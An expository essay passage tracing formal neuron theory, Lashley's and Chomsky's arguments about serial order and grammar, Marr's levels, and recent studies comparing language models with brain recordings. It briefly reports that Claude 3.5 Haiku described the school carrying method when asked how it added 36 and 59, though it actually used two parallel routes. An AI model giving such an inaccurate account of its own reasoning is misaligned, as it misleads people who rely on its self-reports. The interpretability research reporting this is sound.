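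This net would be wrong as an account of the crayfish. An anatomist wouldn't find the other 22 neurons, and a surgeon couldn't remove the delay chains. Wiersma's explanation predicts that the required gap grows with the distance between the synapses, as he found. The net can match this only if someone who already knows the answer rewires it to require a longer gap. Exclusive OR raises the same problem. Damage can distinguish the two nets described earlier because each has separate neurons for the intermediate steps. If a single dendrite computes exclusive OR, those steps have no neurons of their own, and a list of the connections between cells won't reveal them.

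The complexity of neurons also affects von Neumann's question of whether a net that does everything a brain does would fit inside a head. If one neuron can do the work of many switches, counting each of the brain's ten billion neurons as one switch underestimates the brain's capacity. It is hard to say by how much, since the deep network and Spieler's compact unit give such different impressions of the same cell.

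In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi tested whether structure borrowed from dendrites is useful to artificial networks. Each unit in their networks receives its inputs through separate branches, and each branch receives only some of the inputs. On several image-recognition tasks, these networks matched or beat ordinary ones with far fewer adjustable connections. Ordinary networks could also do the tasks, so the branches made the networks more efficient but did not add a new kind of ability. That efficiency may be reason enough for an animal to have dendritic branches, since it has to grow and feed its brain.

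## What language demands of a mechanism: Lashley and Chomsky

However much a single neuron can do, a brain still has to connect its neurons in a way that suits the task. The 1943 theorems give hardly any help with language. Nobody has written the exact specification of English that they require, and researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people who are talking. Lashley and the linguist Noam Chomsky instead asked what any mechanism for language must be able to do, whatever its parts.

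### Lashley's case against chains

Lashley presented "The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior" at the Hixon Symposium in 1948, and it was published in 1951. He asked how people and animals put their actions in the right order. The usual answer was the associative chain, in which each movement, or the sensation it causes, is the stimulus for the next. On this account, someone reciting the alphabet says B because they have just said A.

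A musician's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second in a definite, changing order, which leaves about 60 milliseconds for each. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains that such intervals are often too short for feedback from one response to trigger the next. This rules out chains that depend on feedback from the fingers, but not a chain inside the brain, in which the command for one stroke directly excites the command for the next. Formal neurons with a delay of a millisecond could run such a chain far faster than anyone can play.

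The order of sounds and words causes trouble for both kinds of chain. Fitch and Martins, in *Hierarchical processing in music, language, and action* (2014), repeat Lashley's example of "tire" and "right", which use the same vocal gestures in different orders. If the vowel triggers the next sound, it can't trigger R in one word and T in the other. Lashley showed the same problem with whole words by making up a sentence about a millwright on his right who thinks it right that some rite should symbolise everyone's right to write. The same sound occurs six times, and something different follows it each time. A bilingual speaker can also put one thought into English or German order, so the order doesn't come from the thought either. Language Log's *Ideas and actions* quotes Lashley's conclusion that "the order is imposed by some other agent".

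Lashley found more evidence in mistakes. Someone who says "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen" has used the first sound of "queen" too early, so that word must already have been active. A typist who writes "lokk" for "look" has remembered to double a letter but doubled the wrong one. The psychologist Gary Dell, quoted in Language Log's *Slips of the finger vs. slips of the tongue*, notes that when people swap whole words, nouns usually replace nouns and verbs replace verbs. We'd expect this if the speaker has prepared a pattern with places for each kind of word. Fitch and Martins add the case of starting a coffee machine without putting in any coffee. In a strict chain, each step is the stimulus for the next, so a person who leaves one out should stop.

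In 1969 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren proposed an improvement to chains in which each sound has separate versions for different neighbours, so that the vowel between T and R is not the same unit as the vowel between R and T. This deals with "tire" and "right", but it does much less for sentences. "The boy who patted the dog chased the girl" contains the words "the dog chased the girl", but English speakers know that the boy did the chasing. The word "boy" is five words before "chased", and a longer clause between them could make the distance fifty words.

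### A plan that outlasts its steps

Lashley thought language required a mechanism with several levels. An intention, which he called the determining tendency, lasts for the whole utterance and readies the necessary words together. A separate "schema of order", such as the grammar of German, then selects them one at a time. He suspected that the brain lays out the items in space and scans them. He said that to play a melody backwards, he had to picture the notes and read them in reverse. Pitts and McCulloch had also proposed scanning, but for recognising shapes rather than ordering actions.

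A net of formal neurons can easily keep a plan active. Let neuron P stand for the plan to say "tire" and Q for the plan to say "right", and let each excite itself so that it stays active. If V is the vowel neuron, the sound after the vowel follows from:

*R*(*t*) = *V*(*t*−1) AND *P*(*t*−1)

*T*(*t*) = *V*(*t*−1) AND *Q*(*t*−1)

Lashley's evidence therefore counts against chains but not against formal neurons. Still, the little net doesn't explain much, because it leaves out whatever builds the plan. It has one plan neuron for each word, and a speaker can't have one for every sentence, since people constantly say sentences they have never said before.

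Lashley thought that the same problem arises in all skilled action, even reaching and grasping. He hoped that studying these simpler acts might eventually help to explain "the physiology of logic", which is where McCulloch and Pitts had started. Fitch and Martins consider his ideas largely consistent with modern evidence, but they separate two cases that he treated as one. A monkey eating a peanut grasps, ingests and chews, and each of these actions has its own parts. Chaining can account for such a hierarchy, which has a fixed, shallow depth, but sentences can go deeper.

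### Chomsky's nested sentences

In 1956 Chomsky, McCulloch and Pitts all worked at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* treated a grammar as a device that produces all the sentences of a language and nothing else. The simplest device he considered has finitely many states and produces one word each time it changes state. A net of neurons without a tape is a device of this kind.

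One version, a chain with a longer memory, uses the last *n* words as its state and chooses the next word according to how often it has followed them. Chomsky showed its weakness with an artificial language whose sentences consist of an *a*, any number of *b*'s and another *a*, or of a *c*, any number of *b*'s and another *c*. After *n* *b*'s, the device's state no longer records which letter came first. A device with three states can keep that record through any number of *b*'s, because it stays in one state after *a* and another after *c*. So a finite net with a circle is enough to hold one item for any length of time, which is most of what Lashley's evidence requires.

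Chomsky also claimed that no device based on the last *n* words could distinguish "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, since probably neither string had ever occurred. He underestimated statistical models. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple one that sorts words into classes, and used it to calculate that the first string was about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

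Nesting is a more serious problem for finite devices. English has patterns such as "if S, then S", "either S, or S" and "the man who said that S is arriving today", where S is any statement. Any of these sentences can itself serve as an S, for example:

If either the man who said that it is raining is arriving today, or the roads are icy, then we should stay.

"If" needs its "then", "either" needs its "or", and "man" needs "is arriving". Changing "man" to "men" forces a change to "are arriving", however much text stands between them. The pairs close in the opposite order to the one in which they opened. With two opening words there are four cases:

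| Opening words | Closing words, in order |
|---|---|
| if, if | then, then |
| if, either | or, then |
| either, if | then, or |
| either, either | or, or |

Each opening requires a different ending, so the device must be in a different state after each. Openings of three words require eight states, and openings of *m* words require 2^*m*. If nesting has no limit, no finite number of states is enough. Chomsky concluded that English is not a finite-state language, and so, by Kleene's theorem, no net without a tape can produce exactly the sentences of English.

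This argument depends on English containing nested sentences and excluding mismatched versions of them. For example, "Either it rains, then we leave" is not an English sentence. Containing nested sentences isn't enough, because the set of all strings of English words, including nonsense, contains them too, and a device with one state can produce that set.

A short note by Chomsky in the MIT progress report *Mechanical Translation*, by Yngve, Applegate and colleagues, shows how little is needed to do better. Four rewriting rules produce every string of *a*'s and *b*'s followed by its mirror image:

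Z → *a*Z*a*  Z → *b*Z*b*  Z → *aa*  Z → *bb*

Starting from Z, the first rule gives *a*Z*a*, the second gives *ab*Z*ba*, and the third gives *abaaba*. Each rule adds both members of a pair at once, so the pairs always match. A machine reading the string from left to right would need a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Chomsky called grammars built from rewriting rules phrase-structure grammars. His argument against finite devices doesn't rule them out, but he thought a good description of English needed something stronger. In 1985 Stuart Shieber proved that Swiss German goes beyond rules like these four, because the first object in a series can match the first verb in a series, the second object the second verb, and so on.

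### Why people lose track

One objection is that nobody nests sentences without limit. The linguist Fred Karlsson searched texts in seven European languages and reported in 2007 that clauses nested in the middle of other clauses go at most three deep in writing and two in speech, which a finite device can handle.

Chomsky anticipated the reply that nesting has a limit. He wrote that a finite-state grammar would then be possible, since even a list of sentences is one, but that it would be too complex to be of much use. This is a good argument about grammars written as lists of states, but a weaker one about nets. Twenty levels of "if" or "either" require more than a million states, but twenty neurons already have that many joint states. A net could store the opening words in a row of neurons, one or two for each level, and move the contents along the row as clauses open and close. Such a net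 would be a finite automaton, but it would also be a stack with limited room, and an engineer who described it that way could see how to extend it.

In 1963 Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller argued that a theory should separate what speakers know from the memory limits on how they use it. Chomsky later called these competence and performance. Someone who can multiply needs paper to multiply ten-digit numbers, but the paper doesn't teach them any new arithmetic. One of Chomsky and Miller's examples is "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Most people can't follow it at first, but with a pencil and a minute they work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat and the rat ate the malt. A speaker who had only memorised patterns up to a certain depth of nesting couldn't do this.

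The distinction lets a linguist blame memory for any awkward result, and it sets aside some of the best evidence about the mechanism. Another of Chomsky and Miller's sentences begins "Anyone who feels that if so many more students whom we haven't actually admitted". Lecture slides from Keio University number its dependencies and show six pairs, one inside another, such as "anyone" with a later "is", and "if" with "then". The sentence is hard to read, but many readers find it easier than the one about the rat, which has only three nested pairs of subject and verb. Running out of storage places therefore can't be the whole explanation. In 1965 Chomsky suggested that listeners have trouble interrupting a procedure to carry out the same procedure again. If so, people's failures to understand sentences reveal something about how they parse them that a perfect grammar of English would not.

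### A grammar for every list

Chomsky's stronger method was the transformation, a rule that turns one whole structure into another. One transformation might turn the structure of "The man took the book" into that of "What did the man take?" In his 1965 book *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, phrase-structure rules build an underlying structure for each sentence, and transformations convert it into the form people speak.

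In 1973 Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie published a proof that transformational grammars, as Chomsky had defined them, can generate any set of strings that a Turing machine can list. Stirk (1990), in *The Continuing Importance of Peters and Ritchie*, recalls that the paper circulated widely in photocopies before it came out and caused a stir.

Transformational grammars get this power mostly from deletion. A grammar can build an underlying structure with any amount of padding, use the padding as a tape on which transformations imitate a Turing machine step by step, and then delete it. A three-word sentence may come from a structure with a million words. No general procedure can search all the structures that might produce a given string, because they can be any size.

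Listing a set is also easier than deciding what belongs to it. A machine that lists sentences will eventually print every string in the set, but a string that hasn't appeared after a year may still appear later. For some of the sets that Peters and Ritchie's result covers, no procedure can decide for every string whether it belongs. Janssen and colleagues (1977), in *Restrictions on transformational grammars reducing the generative power*, required a natural language to have such a procedure. They concluded that transformational grammars are too powerful because many of them could not be the grammar of any natural language.

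This is very close to von Neumann's complaint about nets of neurons. Some transformational grammar would generate whatever set of sentences linguists collected, so finding one was no evidence that speakers have grammars of that form. Peters and Ritchie had drawn a more awkward consequence in 1969. Some linguists held that all languages share the same underlying structures and differ only in their transformations. Lists of sentences could not refute this, because strong enough transformations can derive any language from almost any set of underlying structures.

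The result is not an objection to any particular grammar. A grammar of English that produces "Sandwich a ate John" is wrong, whatever other grammars can do, just as one net can fail a test that another would pass. The theorem is also only about strings. Geoffrey Pullum, in *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post*, prefers to call a set of strings a "stringset" and to keep "language" for the systems people use to express meanings. "Old men and women" is one string with two structures, depending on whether "old" applies to the women. Two grammars can produce the same strings but give this one different numbers of structures, and people's judgements about whether it is ambiguous can then decide between them.

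Robert Berwick makes a related distinction in the title of his 1984 article *Strong Generative Capacity, Weak Generative Capacity*. A grammar's weak capacity is the set of strings it produces, and its strong capacity is the set of structures. He wrote that some people "supposed" Peters and Ritchie's result to show that the theory was too powerful. He also doubted that mathematics had settled much in linguistics, apart from Chomsky's proof about finite-state languages. *Grammaire Formelle, Grammaire Générative et Grammaire* (1989) argues more bluntly that mathematics can't be expected to reveal any deep property of human language, but that linguists still have to study their notation mathematically. That seems a fair description of Peters and Ritchie's work. They found a fault in the notation, and linguists spent much of the following decade restricting what transformations could move and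 delete.

### Marr's three levels

Von Neumann's remedy for too general a theory was to study cells. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed something quite different in his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels, which the two ways of multiplying 13 by 24 illustrate:

- The computational level specifies what the system computes and why. Both methods compute a product.
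- The algorithmic level specifies how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as repeated addition, or halving and doubling.
- The implementation level specifies the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears, vacuum tubes or neurons.

Marr thought neuroscientists had neglected the computational level. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He counted Chomsky's grammar as a theory at the computational level because it specifies the structure of a sentence but not how anyone works out that structure.

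Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, defend a similar view against the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who wants research to start from the brain and derive psychological concepts from findings about it. Their example is the barn owl, which can locate a mouse in the dark by sound. In the nucleus laminaris, part of the owl's brainstem, neurons receive inputs through axons of systematically varying length. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have described this arrangement in such detail without already knowing that owls locate sounds.

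Research on how animals locate sounds shows that knowing the task can help researchers find a mechanism, but that different animals may perform the same task differently. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress, who edited the Hixon volume, proposed a mechanism for this task before anyone had seen one. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly earlier. Jeffress supposed that fibres from the two ears run towards each other along a row of neurons, and that each neuron fires only when impulses from both sides arrive together. The impulse from the right ear then gets further along the row before the two meet, so the meeting place indicates the direction of the sound. This is AND with delays, the kind of net that McCulloch and Pitts had described. In the 1980s Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such an arrangement in the owl. Mammals, however, seem to rely more on comparing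 the total activity on the two sides of the brain.

Poeppel and Adolfi also quote Richard Dawkins's remark that biologists inferred the main principles of genetics from outside evidence long before they thought seriously about the gene's molecular structure. Genes turned out to correspond to something physical, but noun phrases may not.

### Phrases and neurons

In 2005 David Poeppel and the linguist David Embick described two obstacles to matching linguistics with neuroscience. First, linguists distinguish many small units and operations, while brain studies of language usually work with broad categories such as syntax and meaning. Second, linguists work with syllables, phrases and clauses, neuroscientists work with dendrites, neurons and cortical columns, and nobody knows how to translate one set of units into the other. According to a passage quoted in a letter to *Inference*, the units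 of linguistic theory "cannot be reduced to the fundamental units currently identified by neuroscience".

The word "currently" matters because, as Poeppel and Adolfi point out, physics and chemistry once failed to fit together in much the same way, and physics had to change before the two fit. They also report progress with small units such as syllables, for which experimenters have found neural counterparts. Part of the difficulty may be verbal, since van der Burght, Trettenbrein and Zaccarella (2023) blame some of the conflicting evidence on researchers who mean different things by "language".

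A brain rhythm with a steady beat could perhaps keep time with syllables, but it can't mark off phrases in the same way because phrases have no typical length. *Aligning syntactic structure to the dynamics of verbal communication* (2025) gives the example of "I", which is a speech sound, a syllable, a word and a noun phrase. The much longer "The ones writing about syntactic recursion" is also a noun phrase.

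Phrases nevertheless affect brain activity. Fitch and Martins describe an experiment by Christophe Pallier and colleagues, who showed people twelve-word strings that were scrambled, made up of phrases of two, three, four or six words, or whole sentences. Parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes were more active when the phrases were longer. The frontal effect remained when nonsense replaced the content words, as in "he futes this dator", so it was not due to meaning. This is good evidence that the brain groups words into phrases. But the scanner averages over huge numbers of neurons, so the result doesn't show how any of them represents a phrase. In Poeppel and Adolfi's terms, it helps with the "maps" problem of where things happen, but not with the "mapping" problem of which neural parts correspond to which linguistic ones.

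One approach is to look for operations that both linguists and neuroscientists could recognise. According to Knott (2014), Poeppel and Embick suggested restating syntactic theory in terms of general classes of computation. A known kind of circuit might be able to join two items or put items in order, but not to form a relative clause. Andrea Martin, who called the existing link between the two kinds of theory "weak, if not absent" in *Language Processing as Cue Integration* (2016), proposed that understanding a sentence consists of combining uncertain cues, as the brain does in perception.

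Researchers have also begun to test particular algorithms. A listener who works top-down expects a phrase before hearing all of it, while one who works bottom-up completes the phrase only when its last word arrives. For "The dog barked", the sentence contains a noun phrase ("the dog") and a verb phrase ("barked"), and the two strategies build these at different moments:

| Strategy | The | dog | barked |
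|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | sentence, noun phrase | nothing new | verb phrase |
| Bottom-up | nothing yet | noun phrase | verb phrase, sentence |

Both build the same three units, but they differ in how many they build at each word, so these counts can distinguish them. *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain* (2025) compared such counts with slow electrical activity in the brain, and the top-down counts fitted best in frontal and temporal areas. These results give evidence about Marr's middle level that neither a grammar nor a brain map provides. The paper says they don't show what computations those areas perform.

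Bolder proposals assign operations to brain rhythms. *Cortical γ-oscillations implement basic language operations* (2025) links the building of phrases to gamma waves, which repeat more than about thirty times a second. The paper treats this link as a working hypothesis, although its title states it as a finding. It also quotes Kazanina and Tavano's demand for a detailed algorithm that specifies how each step happens in real time. Without such an algorithm, it is hard to know what a burst of gamma activity would be evidence for. *The Temporal Dynamics of the Labeling Algorithm During Natural Language Comprehension* (2026) examines one step, determining what type of phrase two words form together, and describes its neural basis as still largely unexplored.

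Another review from 2026, *Linguistics and human brain*, attributes the gap partly to recording techniques and proposes using computational models to bridge it. A working model of language would at least let researchers examine every unit and connection, which they can't do in a human brain.

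## A network that does use language: comparing language models with the brain

Large language models hold conversations, translate, and write long grammatical texts. Universality proofs show only that some transformer could do these things. In written language, the models come close to the fictitious network that von Neumann imagined in 1948, which performs all the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system. Nobody had to describe English completely to build them, because they were trained on enormous amounts of text instead. They are also statistical models of word sequences, a kind of model that Chomsky had thought could give no particular insight into syntax.

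A language model's fluent output doesn't establish how a brain produces language, but researchers can compare the model with a brain, which they couldn't do with the imaginary nets of 1943. They can give the model and a person the same sentence, record every number inside the model, and compare those numbers with recordings from the person's brain.

### From a model's activity to a brain score

Most of the recordings come from two methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, typically every two seconds, in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, usually to locate the source of a patient's epilepsy. It tracks activity to within a fraction of a second, but only where the patient needs electrodes.

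Researchers feed the same sentences to the model and note the activity *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on of the *n* units in one of its layers. For each voxel or electrode, they then fit a linear formula:

predicted response = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Researchers choose *b* and the weights *w* to fit the responses to some of the sentences, use the formula to predict the responses to the others, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. A person's brain responds a little differently each time they encounter the same sentence, so no model can predict the responses perfectly. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation the data allow, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's correlation by it. They call the result a brain score.

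The debate began with *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which tested 43 models in this way on three existing sets of recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in a scanner. In the second, five patients with electrodes read 52 eight-word sentences, and in the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. The best model overall was GPT2-XL, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2019. It came close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and reached 32 per cent for the stories.

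The ceilings were low, at correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. A perfect score for the passages meant a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The rest may be noise, or activity that three readings of each sentence could not measure reliably.

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), while skill at other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, made no difference. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that GPT2-XL had an average brain score of about 51 per cent before training, when its weights were random, and suggested that the transformer's architecture might be somewhat brain-like.

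### Leaks, sentence length and word position

Each layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 units, but the larger of the two passage experiments contained only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, the formula can match the sentences used for fitting exactly, so it has to be judged on how well it predicts the others. Schrimpf and colleagues divided the sentences at random, and sentences from the same passage often landed in both groups. Neighbouring sentences produce similar responses because recordings drift slowly and the sentences share a topic. Someone who has the responses to sentences 2 and 4 of a passage can make a decent guess at the response to sentence 3 without reading it.

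To measure this leak, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a baseline that contains no words. It represents only which passage, sentence or story an item belongs to, and which items are close to it in time. With randomly divided data, the baseline predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three data sets. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline's score fell to zero, by design. GPT2-XL's scores also fell, but stayed above zero. The leak had also reversed some comparisons. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL had seemed to predict best, but the middle layers did once the leak was removed.

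The same group had already asked what explained GPT2-XL's remaining success. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) first predicted the passage recordings from just the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. They then added static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, then features for word senses and sentence structure, and finally GPT2-XL itself. The table gives the share of the variation in the recordings that they could predict at each stage, with nine people in the first experiment and six in the second.

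| Features available | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The same, plus static word vectors | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| The same, plus GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |

In the second experiment, length, position and static word vectors together outperformed GPT2-XL. They did not in the first experiment, but adding GPT2-XL to all the simpler features improved their combined score by only half a percentage point.

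Feghhi and colleagues could also explain why a model with random weights predicts brain activity so well. They added up the model's activity over all the words in a sentence. Even with random weights, the units' average activity is above zero, so longer sentences get larger totals. The model also attaches a code to each position in the text. In an untrained model these codes are random, but the same position always gets the same code, so the model's activity is similar for sentences at the same place in different passages. In the later analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, position and the number of words accounted for more than 98 per cent of what the untrained model predicted in each data set. The untrained model's success can therefore be explained without supposing that its architecture is brain-like.

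Simple features accounted for over 85 per cent of what the trained GPT2-XL predicted in the passage data, over 80 per cent for the single sentences and nearly everything for the stories. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared once Hadidi and colleagues compared only models that take context into account.

These results remove most of the support for the two conclusions of 2021, but they don't show that models and brains have nothing in common. Static word vectors contain information about meaning, so part of the match is probably real, even if a transformer isn't needed to produce it. Word position may also be more than a nuisance, since activity at many electrodes in the single-sentence recordings rises from word to word, apparently because the reader is building up the sentence's meaning. Large models are also more likely than small ones to fit noise when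 data are scarce. Hadidi and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three data sets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had divided its data at random.

### Larger models and later layers

The best reply so far comes from Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. They recorded from ten epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and analysed 160 electrodes in eight of them. They held out continuous stretches of the podcast for testing, which largely avoids the leak. Larger models predicted the recordings better, up to about 7 billion parameters. To rule out differences in training text as the explanation, they compared four models trained on the same collection. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did better than the smallest, with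 125 million, at about a third of the electrodes. The smallest did better than an untrained copy of itself, static word vectors and features of speech sounds. These results are much stronger evidence that something a model learns about words in context is also present in the brain's response.

Beyond 7 billion parameters, though, the models kept getting better at predicting the podcast's words but not brain activity. Hong and colleagues suspect that 5,000 words contain too few of the rare constructions that only the largest models have mastered. Prediction may also not be what models and brains share. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what will come next and corrects itself when it is wrong. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, doubt that the success of language models supports this theory. A model trained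 to predict words has to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and a brain could use the same features without being built to predict.

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used brain recordings from nine patients listening to the same podcast to find when, relative to the start of a word, each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers best predicted brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains the classical speech region called Broca's area, deeper layers matched later activity, with a correlation of 0.85 between depth and time. At the temporal pole, the best time moved from about 100 milliseconds before the start of the word for the first layer to about 400 milliseconds after it for the last. Near the auditory cortex, they found no such order. Artificial layers made by blending the first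 and last layers gave a weaker relation between depth and time, so a gradual shift from the previous word to the current one does not fully explain the effect.

This result is intriguing, but each layer passes on most of what it receives, so the 48 layers are not independent pieces of evidence. The order also takes a different physical form in each system. A transformer works through its layers in a single pass without circles and can process many words in parallel, while the brain goes through the corresponding sequence over time within one region. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network, one with circles, might be a better model of the brain.

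Goldstein and colleagues also tried features from traditional linguistics, which predicted the recordings less well and gave no orderly sequence. But the syntactic features were only grammatical labels for a word and a few words related to it, which is much simpler than a grammar of nested phrases. The researchers acknowledged that other versions might do better.

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. Language models predicted activity in much the same brain regions in all three languages. The choice of layer made little difference, and representations of words in context did not consistently predict activity better than static word vectors. Yang and colleagues think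 the models' success mostly reflects information about words that is preserved from layer to layer, rather than a way of computing shared with the brain. These findings count against the idea that successive layers correspond to successive brain regions, but they don't refute Goldstein and colleagues' result, because a scan every two seconds can't show the order of events within half a second.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) is much harsher. Jia calls any reproducible statistical match a "correspondence" and reserves "alignment" for one that passes several further tests. The match must beat a set of controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains (the relational test), depend on a particular feature of the model, and come close to the agreement among brain recordings themselves. None of the 146 comparisons in the final analysis passed, but the tests may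 be too strict to be informative. A model had to beat whichever control did best, and some controls kept much of the model's real information, such as one that only shuffled the labels of the layers. In the podcast data, even another person's brain activity failed the relational test when Jia used it in place of a model, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence about how brain-like it is.

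### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Even a high and trustworthy brain score would not show which parts of a model's layer carry the information relevant to the brain. As *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains, good predictions show only that the layer contains this information in a form that a linear formula can use. The comparison thus relates two systems that nobody fully understands, the brain and the model. Researchers described the difficulty of understanding models in 2023, in Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*. They knew exactly what arithmetic each unit performs, but not why all this arithmetic results in the behaviour they observed.

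In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer without any carrying, whereas schools teach students to add the last digits first and carry the 1 to the tens.

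When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It presumably learned this explanation from texts in which people explain addition, and learned separately to add, in whatever way helped it predict the next token. Both the correct answer and the explanation fit the school method, so anyone who relied on them would have inferred the wrong mechanism.

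To find the right one, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of the model from units that are easier to interpret, and traced which units contributed to the answer. They then tested their account by suppressing or activating the corresponding patterns in the real model and checking whether the output changed as expected. The same kind of evidence distinguished the two exclusive-OR nets, but the researchers could intervene far more delicately than with von Neumann's fire hose because they could read and change any number in the model.

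The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of work. The model's weights determine everything it does and had been available all along, but someone still had to find the two routes it uses for addition. Von Neumann had suspected that a list of the connections in the visual brain might be the simplest description of what it does. For addition in the language model, at least, there was a much shorter and more useful description.

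### Does each neuron stand for one thing?

Lindsey and colleagues used substitute units because most researchers thought a model's own neurons were too hard to interpret. A neuron in a language model adds up weighted inputs and puts out a number. On the usual view, each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts, and each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but a thousand form almost half a million. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to translate the neurons' activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

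Several findings from 2026 suggest that this detour was less necessary than people had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations based on a model's own neurons can be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood one at a time, and estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In November Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

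This only loosely resembles McCulloch's idea that the firing of a neuron stands for a proposition. In the 1943 theory, every neuron in a net without circles automatically stands for a proposition, because some condition on the inputs makes it fire. A formal neuron that fires for "cat or stock exchange" satisfies the theory as well as one that fires for "cat". The 2026 findings are about whether these conditions are mostly simple enough for a person to recognise, which the theory left open. The findings therefore have more in common with the frog's convexity detectors than with the theorems.

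The neurons also differ from McCulloch's in how they signal. McCulloch's either fire or stay silent, whereas these respond by degrees, like the frog's fibres, and their positive and negative activity can have different jobs. The old difficulty about meaning remains, because researchers choose a neuron's label by looking at what activates it and how it affects the output. A neuron labelled "cat" might respond to small furry animals in general.

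Mechanisms should be easier to trace if single neurons are easier to interpret, but each neuron is only one part of a mechanism. A researcher could fully understand a neuron for "ends in 6" without learning that the model adds along two routes.

### Useful hypotheses or good predictors?

Schrimpf and colleagues proposed that networks such as GPT2-XL can serve as hypotheses about what the brain computes, though they wrote that any such model is "surely oversimplified and ultimately wrong". There is a good case for using them this way. A language model makes a definite prediction for any sentence, even an untested one, and covers the whole path from written words to a measurable response. A theory of grammar usually covers much less of that path. The approach also works outside the laboratory's usual material. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* applied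 it to eight Japanese speakers who each spent about three hours talking with an experimenter while in a scanner.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined what GPT-2 XL missed in people's responses to stories, and found mainly social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Further training on these subjects improved the model's predictions of brain activity. Experimenters can also alter a model to test what depends on its match with the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models altered to match the brain less did worse on linguistic tasks than control models did. This is better evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that the information shared with the brain matters for using language. However, the experimenters altered the models and not the brain, so the result can't show what the brain does with that information.

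Critics object that a system can share another's behaviour, and even much of its internal information, without sharing its mechanism. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made this point about reasoning in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. An earlier study had found that the more text a model writes before answering a problem, the longer people take over the same problem. Vankov and colleagues replied that this correlation doesn't show a common cause in the two systems. For example, multiplying by repeated addition and multiplying by halving and doubling both tend to take longer when the first number is larger, so their times would correlate although the two methods work differently. Models and people also learn differently. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a language model trains on text equivalent to hundreds or thousands of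 years of listening, while children learn from speech, sight and the company of other people.

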